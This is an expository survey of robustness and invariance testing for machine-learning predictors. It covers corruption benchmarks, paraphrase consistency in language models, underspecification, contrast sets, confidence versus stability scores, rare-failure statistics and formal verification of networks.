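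ImageNet-C also made it possible to test whether more accurate networks were also more robust to corruption. ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9% on clean photographs, compared with 43.5% for the older AlexNet, and it made fewer errors on corrupted ones too. But corruption raised the two networks' error rates by about the same amount, so most of ResNet-50's advantage on corrupted photographs came from its higher accuracy on clean ones.

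### Names, numbers and wording in language models

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind on language models. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. They then filled in the blanks 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test. A model that solved each template either every time or never would get the same score on all 50 versions.

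None of the 25 models scored the same on every version of the questions. The gap between best and worst scores was more than 12 points for one small model and around 15 for another. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. 21 of the models scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their scores on the new versions, possibly because some of the originals had been in the training data. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, had a negligible drop from its original score. Mirzadeh and colleagues also added a sentence that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer, as if a problem about the price of notebooks mentioned that some of them were blue, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. They concluded that the models imitated reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

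Later work weakens that conclusion. New numbers usually change the correct answer, so the test checks whether the model is still right. This is fair only if the new arithmetic is as easy as the old. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) found that the main GSM-Symbolic questions contained systematically larger numbers than the originals, which explained part or all of the decline for several models. It re-evaluated 20 models with a statistical method that allows for differences in difficulty between questions, and found a significant effect for only eight. Just two seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data. The 12 models without a significant effect may still have one that is too small to detect with 100 templates.

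Other tests from 2026 also suggest that simple changes harm stronger models less. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change to the same 100 problems, each at several strengths. Distracting sentences caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The stronger models mostly handled changes in format and wording.

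A small trial in *INDUCTION* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles, replaced every symbol with a made-up word, so that $P$ became "Foo" and $R$ became "Blorp". GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 73.3%, and Gemini 3's fell from 40.0% to 33.3%. With 30 puzzles, each of these is a net change of two correct answers, but many more answers could have changed between right and wrong. If six of GPT-5.2's right answers had become wrong and eight of its wrong answers had become right, the net change would still be two, but 14 of the 30 outcomes would have changed. An invariance test should therefore report how often individual answers change as well as the two accuracies.

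### Equal held-out scores, different behaviour under stress

The best evidence that these tests are needed even when a predictor has a high held-out score comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors with nearly the same held-out performance. The predictor the developer gets then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training.

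Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Data from this early period, however plentiful, determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 per day with either $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$ or $\beta=0.7$ and $D=2$, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But by the standard formula for this model, 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version and less than 5% in the second.

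The same thing happens with large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random starting point. On ordinary test photographs, their accuracies averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on one type of corruption was hard to predict from its accuracy on ordinary photographs or on other corruptions. Copies of a larger network, pre-trained on far more data, showed the same pattern, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast.

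They also trained ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease on retinal images from four types of camera, then tested them on images from a fifth. The copies differed only in how the last stage of training began. Their performance varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set, and chance would rarely produce so large a difference. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth, so a clinic with the fifth camera could not have chosen between them from their held-out results.

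A strict invariance test would photograph the same eyes with both cameras, but the camera experiment tested performance on labelled images of different patients. Another of their experiments comes closer. They trained 100 versions of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, and compared the rating for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with the rating for "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking". A version that doesn't use gender should give equal ratings. The versions scored similarly on the standard test, from 0.87 to 0.90, but the correlation between these rating differences and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

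These results are the strongest argument for invariance tests, because the tests can distinguish between predictors that held-out data can't. Retraining also helps find the cause of a failure. If every retrained copy fails in the same way, making that mistake probably helps a model fit the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. If only some copies fail, a model can learn a better predictor from the same data, and a developer may be able to find one by testing several copies.

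### Passing without being any good

A program that answers "healthy" for every patient passes every invariance test, because tilting, blurring or replacing the scan never changes its answer. Training for invariance can produce this kind of model. When Veitch and colleagues set their invariance penalty too high on a task about how two sentences relate, the model gave the same answer for every pair.

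A predictor can also be useful on ordinary data and still ignore changes that matter. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied a network with competitive accuracy on ImageNet. For almost any image, they could construct another that looked like something entirely different but received exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes. They trace the problem partly to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using the rest. If texture alone identifies every dog in the training data, the loss does little to make the network learn what a dog's head looks like.

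Training against adversarial examples can make excessive invariance worse. Suppose the smallest change that turns a certain 3 into a 5 has size 0.3, while some changes as large as 0.5 leave it a 3. No single limit on the size of the changes a network resists will prevent errors in both cases. If the network resists all changes up to 0.2, it may still misclassify the 3 after a harmless change of 0.5, but if it resists all changes up to 0.4, it must classify the new 5 as a 3.

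Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that was mathematically guaranteed to classify 87% of the test digits correctly even if each pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then made changes within that limit that were meant to turn one digit into another. The network agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images that a program had altered and on only 12% of those that people had altered. The guarantee was mathematically sound, but it rested on the false assumption that such changes never alter the correct label.

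Developers can also train on the changes they test. If they add tilted copies of every scan to the training data, the classifier may pass the tilt test without becoming more stable under blur or glare. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur didn't carry over to other types. They therefore ask developers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions, and to state clearly if they have.

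General methods for learning invariance don't always work either. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, study a simple case that resembles data from two hospitals. Some features reflect the disease itself, and others accompany it to a degree that varies by hospital. If a classifier gives the accompanying features at least as much influence as the disease features, it does no better than chance at some possible hospital, because the two kinds of evidence cancel out there. They prove that, when features far outnumber examples, some problems of this kind have the following property: any linear classifier that fits all its training data with a clear margin almost certainly has this fault. A method that doesn't have to fit every example can find a nearly invariant classifier from the same data. Large networks often fit all their training data, so developers who train for invariance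 still have to test for it.

### Adding changes that should alter the answer

The best reply to these objections is to pair each invariance test with one in which the answer must change. Besides checking that the classifier ignores a tilt, the clinic could check that it distinguishes a patient's scans from before and after the disease appeared. The program that always answers "healthy" would fail this second test every time, even though it always passes the tilt test.

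Ribeiro and colleagues ran two such tests on models that decide whether two questions are duplicates. If both questions mention Hillary Clinton, replacing her name with the same new name in both should not change the answer. BERT failed this invariance test in 11.8% of cases and RoBERTa in 9.4%. Replacing the name in only one question should make the answer "not duplicates", but BERT failed this test in 35.1% of cases and RoBERTa in 30.1%. Both models were 91% accurate on the standard test data. The invariance test alone would have missed the larger problem, that the models' predictions depended too little on whom the questions were about.

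A program that always answers "not duplicates" still passes both tests. To rule this out, the tester has to start with questions that are duplicates and check, before changing any names, that the model recognises them as duplicates.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to test examples that usually change the correct label. For instance, one sentence says an astronaut's career "followed a normal progression once she was picked", and changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of events. An example and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model gets credit for the set only if it is right on every version. A constant answer therefore fails any set that contains two different labels. A model that is right on 80% of the sentences in sets of four could be right on 20% to 80% of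 whole sets, depending on how its errors cluster.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten language datasets, and performance fell by up to 25% compared with the original test sets. The experts who wrote the examples didn't look at any model's answers, so they weren't just collecting one model's mistakes. One person could often produce 1,000 examples in about a week, though the effort varied greatly between datasets. This labor is the main drawback of pairing, because changing the correct answer on purpose usually takes someone who knows what the new answer should be, whereas a computer can tilt thousands of scans automatically.

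As Gardner and colleagues point out, contrast sets can show that a model is wrong near a given example but can't confirm that it is right, because nobody can label every possible edit. The same is true of invariance tests, since changes can be combined in more ways than anyone could try. The eye-scan classifier might pass the tilt test and the before-and-after test on 1,000 patients and still fail on a tilted scan with glare.

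## Whether invariance adds anything to confidence

Suppose the eye-scan classifier labels two scans "diseased", each with confidence 0.8, and the clinic then tilts, brightens and blurs both. One scan keeps its label throughout, while the other becomes "healthy" after a slight blur. The stable answer seems more trustworthy, but checking stability takes another run of the classifier for every altered copy, whereas confidence comes with the original answer. The extra runs are worthwhile only if stable answers are right more often than unstable answers with the same confidence.

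### Early evidence in favour

In *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018) tested whether invariance improves on confidence for individual images. They altered each photograph in five ways, such as mirroring it or raising its contrast, and trained a small network to predict from a classifier's outputs whether the classifier was wrong. On STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, confidence alone separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.807. The small network reached 0.813 using the scores for the original photograph, and 0.846 when it also received the scores for the altered copies. On ImageNet, the copies raised the AUROC only from 0.866 to 0.875. The method needs labelled examples of the classifier's mistakes.

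Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, compared whole models instead. Their measure, effective invariance, combines stability with confidence. If a classifier has confidence $\hat p$ on an image and $\hat p_t$ on an altered copy, then

$$\mathrm{EI}=\begin{cases}\sqrt{\hat p\,\hat p_t} & \text{if both get the same label,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

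If the labels match and the confidences are 0.9 and 0.7, the score is √0.63, or about 0.79. The researchers averaged this score over each test set for 150 ImageNet models, rotating the photographs by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Models with higher averages were more accurate on both ordinary and shifted photographs, with correlations of about 0.9 or higher. A single model's average also closely tracked its accuracy across many corrupted versions of the test set.

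A developer could use this pattern to compare models without labels, but it doesn't show which of the two scans the clinic should trust. Better models could be both more accurate and more stable even if each model's unstable answers were right as often as its stable ones. Effective invariance also includes confidence, which could account for part of the correlation. Deng and colleagues found that, on shifted test sets, average confidence alone did not follow accuracy closely, and the combined score followed it somewhat better than label agreement alone.

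### Why a changed answer implies a small margin

Kalita and Singh ask whether stability contains information that the classifier's original output lacks. Their argument starts from the logit margin. Suppose a classifier gives a scan logits of 3 for "healthy", 2 for "mild" and −1 for "severe", so the margin is 1. A slight tilt changes the logits to 2.4, 2.6 and −1, and the answer becomes "mild". The logits have moved by −0.6, 0.6 and 0, a movement of length √(0.36 + 0.36) = 0.85. Multiplying this by √2 gives 1.2, which is more than the margin. They prove that this holds whenever an answer changes. If $\gamma$ is the margin and $\Delta$ the list of movements,

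$$\gamma\le\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert.$$

The proof takes three steps:

1. For the answer to change, some rival class has to catch up with the original winner. The rival's logit must rise relative to the winner's by at least $\gamma$.
2. If the winner's logit moves by an amount of size $a$ and the rival's by an amount of size $b$, the rival can gain at most $a+b$. So $\gamma\le a+b$.
3. Since $(a-b)^2$ can't be negative, $a+b\le\sqrt2\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. The length $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ includes both movements, so it is at least $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$.

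In the example, logit movements of −0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 together have a length of 0.47. Multiplying that by √2 gives 0.66, which is too small to change the answer. A large movement can also leave the answer unchanged. If all three logits rise by 2, the length is 3.5, but "healthy" still has the highest logit.

Whether an answer changes therefore depends on its margin and on how the logits move. The original output already contains the margin, so stability can add information only through the movement. Suppose 100 scans get identical logits and the classifier is right on 80 of them. If a tilt changes 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, the stable and unstable groups are both 80% right, and the clinic learns nothing from the test. If the tilt instead changes 5% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, unstable answers are right 29% of the time and stable ones 88%.

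Kalita and Singh state this as a redundancy condition. Let $z$ be the original logits. If, among inputs with the same $z$, the movement is independent of whether the answer is right, then

$$\Pr(\text{right}\mid z,\text{ stability})=\Pr(\text{right}\mid z).$$

No score that uses stability can then rank answers better than the best possible score computed from the original logits. Confidence may rank them less well than that best score, so experiments still have to compare confidence directly with scores that use stability.

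### Results on clean images

Kalita and Singh made six mild changes to each image: a two-degree rotation, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. They recorded the share of the six copies that kept the original label, which they call label stability, and the average change in confidence. Their consistency score is the average of label stability and one minus the average change in confidence. If five of six copies keep the label and confidence moves by 0.06 on average, the score is (0.83 + 0.94)/2, or 0.89.

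The experiment consisted of 201 evaluations, with three random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. The datasets were CIFAR-10, STL-10, photographs of landscapes and buildings, and OCTMNIST, a set of small retinal images. Most models combined a fixed pre-trained network with a newly trained output layer. The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Models | Runs | Confidence | Consistency score | Label stability alone |
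|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, new output layer | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Transformers, new output layer | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks fully trained on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Mixture of 13 networks, new output layer | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Combinations of five output layers | 36 | 0.854 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

Plain confidence did better in every row. For the convolutional networks in the first row, the difference was 0.057, with a 95% interval from 0.043 to 0.073, and computing the consistency score took 8 to 15 times as long. Changing the formula didn't eliminate the difference. Stability was least useful among answers with confidence of at least 0.9, where a warning would matter most. For those answers, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, hardly better than guessing, while the margin still had an AUROC of 0.773.

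To test the redundancy condition, the researchers also sorted each run's images into ten groups by margin and checked whether the size of the movement separated right answers from wrong ones within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515, so right and wrong answers with similar margins moved by almost the same amount. Most of the images that changed label had small margins, so the clinic could have identified them without altering any images.

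### Averaging the copies

The copies are more useful if the clinic averages their predictions, a method called test-time augmentation. If the original scan and two copies get disease probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.35, the average is 0.43 and the answer changes from "diseased" to "healthy". For the networks fully trained on CIFAR-10, Kalita and Singh found that average confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for ordinary confidence. They had predicted that no score of this general type would beat confidence on clean images. On the mixture of 13 networks, both scores had an AUROC of 0.865.

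Averaging doesn't conflict with the redundancy condition, because it can give a better estimate of the probabilities than the original output did. Averaging may also explain Bahat and Shakhnarovich's gain. Their small network received all the scores for the copies, so it could have learned a weighted average as well as a measure of disagreement.

But averaging a model's predictions over altered copies of an input can produce worse predictions. *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (2020) analyses how averaging makes some correct predictions wrong, and proposes learning a weight for each kind of copy. Simple averaging works best when the average prediction over the copies is close to the prediction for the original. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) reports that this condition fails systematically in tests on small images of tissue, skin and blood cells.

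### Noise and deliberate attacks

Stability is more useful when the original output is misleading. Kalita and Singh tested the 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10 on 19 kinds of corrupted image. Across all 19, the consistency score was slightly worse than confidence, with an AUROC of 0.828 against 0.835. But on the four kinds of noise, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. Noise made the networks overconfident by 38 points on average. Blurring a noisy image removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. A score based on blur alone reached an AUROC of 0.878 under noise, compared with 0.753 for the margin.

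The same consistency score was about 0.04 worse than the margin on blurred images, so the clinic would need to know that noise was the problem before relying on the score. The researchers therefore tried to learn how to combine stability with confidence. The table shows how much adding stability raised the AUROC under noise, depending on the labelled images used to fit the combination.

| Labelled images used to fit the combination | Gain under noise |
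|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | 0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Clean images only | 0.009 |
| Corruptions other than noise | 0.002 |

The gain nearly disappeared without labelled examples of similar noise. Consistency was also worse than confidence for estimating overall accuracy on corrupted images. Average thresholded confidence was off by 4.9 points when it used confidence and by 12.4 when it used the consistency score. These results limit what a developer can conclude from Deng and colleagues' correlations, although the two teams used different measures and models.

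Adversarial examples are a harder case. Kalita and Singh used a standard attack that repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the classifier's error. When each pixel could change by at most 2 levels out of 255, the smallest limit they used, the consistency score separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. Confidence scored below 0.5 because the attack made the classifier very confident in its wrong answers. At the largest limit, 8 levels, the AUROCs were 0.73 and 0.02, respectively.

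A figure of 0.02 means that attacked images nearly always had higher confidence than clean ones, so a detector that flagged unusually high confidence would have reached 0.98. At the smallest budget, that detector would reach only 0.63, and stability clearly does better. A better detector used the same six changes but measured how far the network's internal features moved, and it reached between 0.89 and 0.94 at all three budgets.

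An attacker who knows about the consistency check can also try to make the wrong answer stable. On four networks with a budget of 4 levels, a heavy penalty on instability reduced the detector's AUROC from 0.81 to 0.09. But only 6% of these attacks changed the classifier's answer, compared with 98% of ordinary ones, so most of the images that escaped detection had not fooled the classifier. A lighter penalty served the attacker better. With a budget of 8 levels, 86% of attacks still succeeded, and the detector's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. Kalita and Singh tried only one form of this attack, and a stronger one might do better.

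### Stable but wrong predictions

On the retinal images, the classifiers often kept the same wrong prediction when the images were transformed. One convolutional network had a mean consistency score of 0.93 but an accuracy of 63%, a gap of 30 points, compared with 1 to 7 points for convolutional networks on the other datasets. The low resolution contributed a little to the gap, because a two-degree rotation left these 28-by-28-pixel images unchanged, so the classifiers always passed that test.

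Label shift explained more of the gap than pre-training on everyday photographs did. A network trained only on retinal images still had a gap of 21 points. In the training data, 47% of images were normal and 8% showed drusen, small deposits under the retina, while the test set had equal numbers of all four classes. The convolutional network recognised only 12% of the drusen cases, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other answers.

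When the new class frequencies are known, the Bayes' rule correction from earlier adds ln(new frequency/old frequency) to each class's logit. This is ln(0.25/0.08) = 1.14 for drusen and ln(0.25/0.472) = −0.64 for normal eyes. Drusen therefore gains 1.78 on "normal", enough to change the answer on any scan where drusen had trailed by less. Across 33 runs, the correction reduced the average gap from 26.4 to 16.2 points and raised the share of drusen cases recognised from 14% to 53%. When class frequencies were estimated from unlabelled images, the gap fell only to 22.4 points. The rest of the gap remains unexplained.

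Kalita and Singh then deliberately recreated the problem by removing 98% of the bird and cat photographs from CIFAR-10's training data and testing on equal numbers of each class. The network recognised 9% of birds and cats, but it gave an average of 82% of the altered copies in these two classes the same label as the originals. An invariance test can therefore give a reassuring result for a class that the classifier almost never recognises.

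### A certificate against changed answers

The margin inequality also has a practical use that doesn't depend on stability predicting correctness. It lets a developer certify that an answer is unlikely to change under the six alterations, without altering the new image. The method has three steps:

1. Take a sample of unlabelled images, apply all six changes to each, and record √2 times the largest movement of the logits.
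2. To allow a failure rate of $\beta$, set the threshold from these values by the rule of split conformal prediction, with $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$.
3. Certify a new image if its margin is above the threshold.

With 19 scans and $\beta$ = 5%, the threshold is the largest value in the sample. If that is 4.2, a two-class classifier needs a confidence above 0.985 for certification. A certified answer can change only if the new image's own value exceeds the threshold. If the images are exchangeable, this happens with probability at most $\beta$, so

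$$\Pr(\text{certified and changed})\le\beta.$$

At $\beta$ = 5%, the method certified 23% of images across 84 runs, and certified answers changed for at most 0.3% of the images in any run. Certified answers were right 98.9% of the time and uncertified answers 82.6%, because certification selects answers with large margins. The share certified ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10. The 5% limit on certified answers that change is a share of all images, so when a method certifies only 1.2% of images, the limit would hold even if every certified answer changed.

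With a threshold set on clean images, the method certified only 0.02% to 0.8% of corrupted images. None of the certified answers changed, but so few certificates are of little use. The method needs no labels, so the clinic could set a new threshold using its own scans. That would restore the guarantee against changed answers, but a certified answer could still be wrong.

### Agreement under paraphrase

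Kalita and Singh's study is a single preprint. They fixed five of their predictions before running the attack experiments, which makes those results more credible, but most of the images were small and all the changes were mild. A vision-language model, rather than people, checked that a sample of the altered images kept their labels. Bahat and Shakhnarovich's small gain on ImageNet is consistent with their findings, but used an older classifier and a different method.

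Language models provide a more independent comparison. The simplest baseline is agreement among repeated answers to the same question, and paraphrasing the question is worthwhile only if it improves on this. In one test on school arithmetic, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.891 for agreement among repeated answers, compared with 0.694 for a score based on token probabilities and 0.636 for stated confidence.

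Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compared the two on 16 models. They also tried a third method, which puts a related but irrelevant sentence before the question and measures how much the spread of answers changes. For example, a question about visitors to Buckingham Palace might follow a remark that many tourists visited an ancient castle. The table gives the average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

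| Questions | Repetition | Paraphrase | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| Arithmetic | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| School statistics | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| Long factual answers | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| Programming | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| Short factual answers | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |

Agreement under paraphrase did worse than repetition on all six sets, possibly because another language model writes the paraphrases and may change the meaning. The added sentence did better than both paraphrase and repetition, so some irrelevant changes may reveal more than others. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model's answer stays the same when it has learned a fact and changes when it hasn't, which would break the redundancy condition. However, the method took 60 answers per question, and their comparison doesn't include token probabilities. They also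 found questions on which models were consistently wrong, especially in statistics.

Training a model to answer consistently can make consistency a worse sign of correctness. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, studied models that answer yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They asked each question in several wordings, then again without the image. After they trained one model for consistency, the share of questions whose answer changed with the wording fell from 43% to 4%, but the share of answers that stayed the same without the image rose from 55% to 81%. Half of the correct answers were "yes", so even a model that answered perfectly with the image and always said "yes" without it would keep about half of its answers. The test had only 98 questions, but 81% is well above half.

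On a larger set, a more lightly trained version of the same model was right on 96% of its stable answers and only 40% of its unstable ones. But 95% of the stable answers were the same without the X-ray. The model could apparently guess many answers from the question, since some findings were much more common than others. Such guesses would fail at a hospital where those frequencies differ. Confidence would give little warning, because Sadanandan and Behzadan found that answers that were stable with or without the image also tended to be confident. *PSF-Med* (2026), a related study of medical models, also reports that models without access to the image can have low rates of changed answers. Asking each question once more without the image can reveal this problem when paraphrases can't.

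## Input spaces too large to sample densely

Every test in the earlier sections runs the predictor on a sample of inputs, and no sample comes close to covering the possible inputs. MNIST images are 28 by 28 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be $2^{784}$ possible images, or about $10^{236}$, and MNIST contains 70,000. A predictor that takes only 20 numbers has the same problem. Dividing the range of each number into ten intervals gives a grid of $10^{20}$ cells. At a million tests per second, testing each cell once would take about three million years.

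Testing can still estimate average accuracy when the input space is too large to sample densely, because Hoeffding's margin doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. Average accuracy weights each input by how often it occurs, so the many images that no camera will ever produce don't affect it.

The size of the input space matters when an average over the sample isn't enough. A failure may be so rare that the sample contains no case of it, or deployment inputs may come from a region the sample doesn't cover. The trust contract may also require that the predictor never make a certain mistake, which is a claim about every input, including those an attacker chooses.

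### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a program fails with probability $p$ on each use, and its developers test it on $n$ independent inputs. The probability that they see no failure is

$$(1-p)^n\le e^{-pn}.$$

If a predictor's failure rate $p$ is larger than $\ln(20)/n$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent random tests is below 5%. Since $\ln(20)$ is about 3, developers who see no failures can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 2,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.15%, whereas the one-sided Hoeffding inequality gives 2.7%. The rule is tighter because the number of failures varies little when failures are rare.

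The table applies it to a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses.

| Tests | Chance of seeing the failure | 95% limit on the failure rate if none occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 1 in 330,000 |

If a program fails on average once in 100,000 uses, it will probably pass all 10,000 of its developers' tests and then fail about 100 times in 10 million uses. A perfect score on those tests is also consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 3,300, which would mean about 3,000 failures in 10 million uses.

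Estimating how often a rare failure occurs takes more tests than observing it once. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth of that rate takes about 10 million tests. Low failure rates matter for widely used systems. The researchers cite a language model that complied with the rules in 99.9441% of cases on its developer's internal safety tests, which means more than 500 violations per million requests.

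### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before deep learning. Regulators expect the most critical flight software to fail less than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, which is 342,000 years for one computer and 342 years for a thousand. In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the usual ways around this don't work. For example, extrapolating from the falling failure rate as programmers fix faults also requires far too much testing.

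Another approach is to run three separately written programs and take a majority vote. If each failed independently once in 10,000 hours, two would fail in the same hour about three times in 100 million hours. But the programmers may all have misunderstood the same requirement, and confirming that joint failures are so rare takes hundreds of millions of hours of testing. The same objection applies to a vote among neural networks trained on the same data.

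Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), asked what someone should believe after a long run without failures. Suppose that person begins by treating all failure rates as equally plausible. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability that the program survives another $t$ hours is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\;t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t},$$

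where $\lambda$ is the failure rate per hour. A program that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, and one chance in a million of surviving another billion. Anyone who is confident of a billion hours after such a test must have had nearly all of that confidence beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence such as the quality of the development process, and concluded that it could not supply the missing confidence.

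*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied similar reasoning to cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse requires $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Waymo reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025, so a large commercial fleet can cover such distances. But a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. A software update also makes the car a different predictor, so counting the old miles assumes that the update caused no new failures. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same test for injuries requires only about 4 million miles.

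### Shift tests, weights, confidence and invariance in many dimensions

A comparison of two folders of scans can become less sensitive as the clinic measures more features. Suppose it measures $d$ independent features, each scaled to a variance of 1, and only one has shifted, by an amount $\delta$. It averages each feature over $n$ scans from each folder and adds up the squared differences between the averages. Chance alone gives this sum a standard deviation of $(2/n)\sqrt{2d}$, and the real shift raises it by $\delta^2$. For the shift to stand out by two standard deviations, the clinic needs

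$$n=\frac{4\sqrt{2d}}{\delta^2}$$

scans in each folder. If $\delta$ is 0.5, that is 160 scans with 50 features and 1,600 with 5,000. The additional features contribute noise but no evidence of the shift. Ramdas and colleagues showed in 2015 that tests based on maximum mean discrepancy also lose power as dimensions increase, if the overall difference between the distributions stays the same. The clinic could compare sharpness alone, but it would have to know in advance that sharpness is what changed.

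When every feature shifts a little, adding features makes the shift easier to detect but reduces the overlap that importance weights need. In the earlier example, blurred scans went from 50% to 90% of the total, and reweighting reduced the effective sample size from 1,000 scans to about 610. Each additional independent feature that shifts this much divides the effective sample size by another 1.64. With ten such features, 1,000 scans give an effective sample size of about seven, and with 20, the developers would need about 20,000 scans to get an effective sample size of one. If 100 independent features each shift only from 50% to 60%, the effective sample size for 1,000 scans is still only about 20. A developer who knows that only two or three features affect the classifier's accuracy can compute the weights from those alone, which restores the overlap but gives a wrong estimate if another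 feature also matters.

A classifier can be very well calibrated on average but uncalibrated in a region with little data. Suppose it gives 10,000 scans a confidence of 0.9 and is right on 9,000 of them. One of these scans came from a rare camera whose images it always misreads, which changes the measured accuracy by only about 0.01 percentage points. If a clinic then buys the camera and uses it for a fifth of its scans, accuracy at this confidence falls to 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Han and colleagues found the same problem with prediction sets in experiments on action recognition and images, where good average coverage hid severe failures on particular classes.

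The main difficulty for invariance tests is the number of ways to combine changes to an input. If a tester can apply or omit each of 20 changes, such as tilting or brightening a scan, each scan has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, combinations. Testing them all on 1,000 scans would take about a billion runs.

A tester who assumes that each failure depends on only a few changes needs far fewer runs. Eight well-chosen combinations can cover every pair of the 20 changes in all four ways (both present, both absent, or either one alone). Random combinations also work if few changes matter. A failure that requires particular settings of ten changes occurs in one of every 1,024 random combinations on average, so about 3,000 random combinations will reveal it with 95% probability. If it requires particular settings of all 20, about 3 million are needed. Kuhn and colleagues found in 2004 that no failure in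 the ordinary software they studied required more than six conditions together, but neural networks may behave differently.

### Proofs that cover a whole region

If a predictor is small and has few inputs, a tester can prove how it behaves instead of sampling. If it takes ten yes-or-no answers, the tester can run it on all 1,024 combinations. Numerical inputs can take infinitely many values, but a network of ReLU units is linear for any fixed pattern of on and off units. A solver can therefore divide the inputs into cases by pattern and check each case with linear algebra.

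*Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that proves properties of a network over whole ranges of inputs, and tested it on experimental networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and 300 ReLU units. These units have $2^{300}$ possible on-off patterns, but the solver considers a unit's on and off cases separately only when it has to. It proved, for example, that a network's output stays within a set limit whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Some proofs took hours, and the paper also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large networks.

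Such a proof also needs a precise statement of what to prove. An engineer can write "distant and much slower" as limits on two numbers, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a diseased eye, so developers usually prove only that a prediction stays the same under any small change to a given image.

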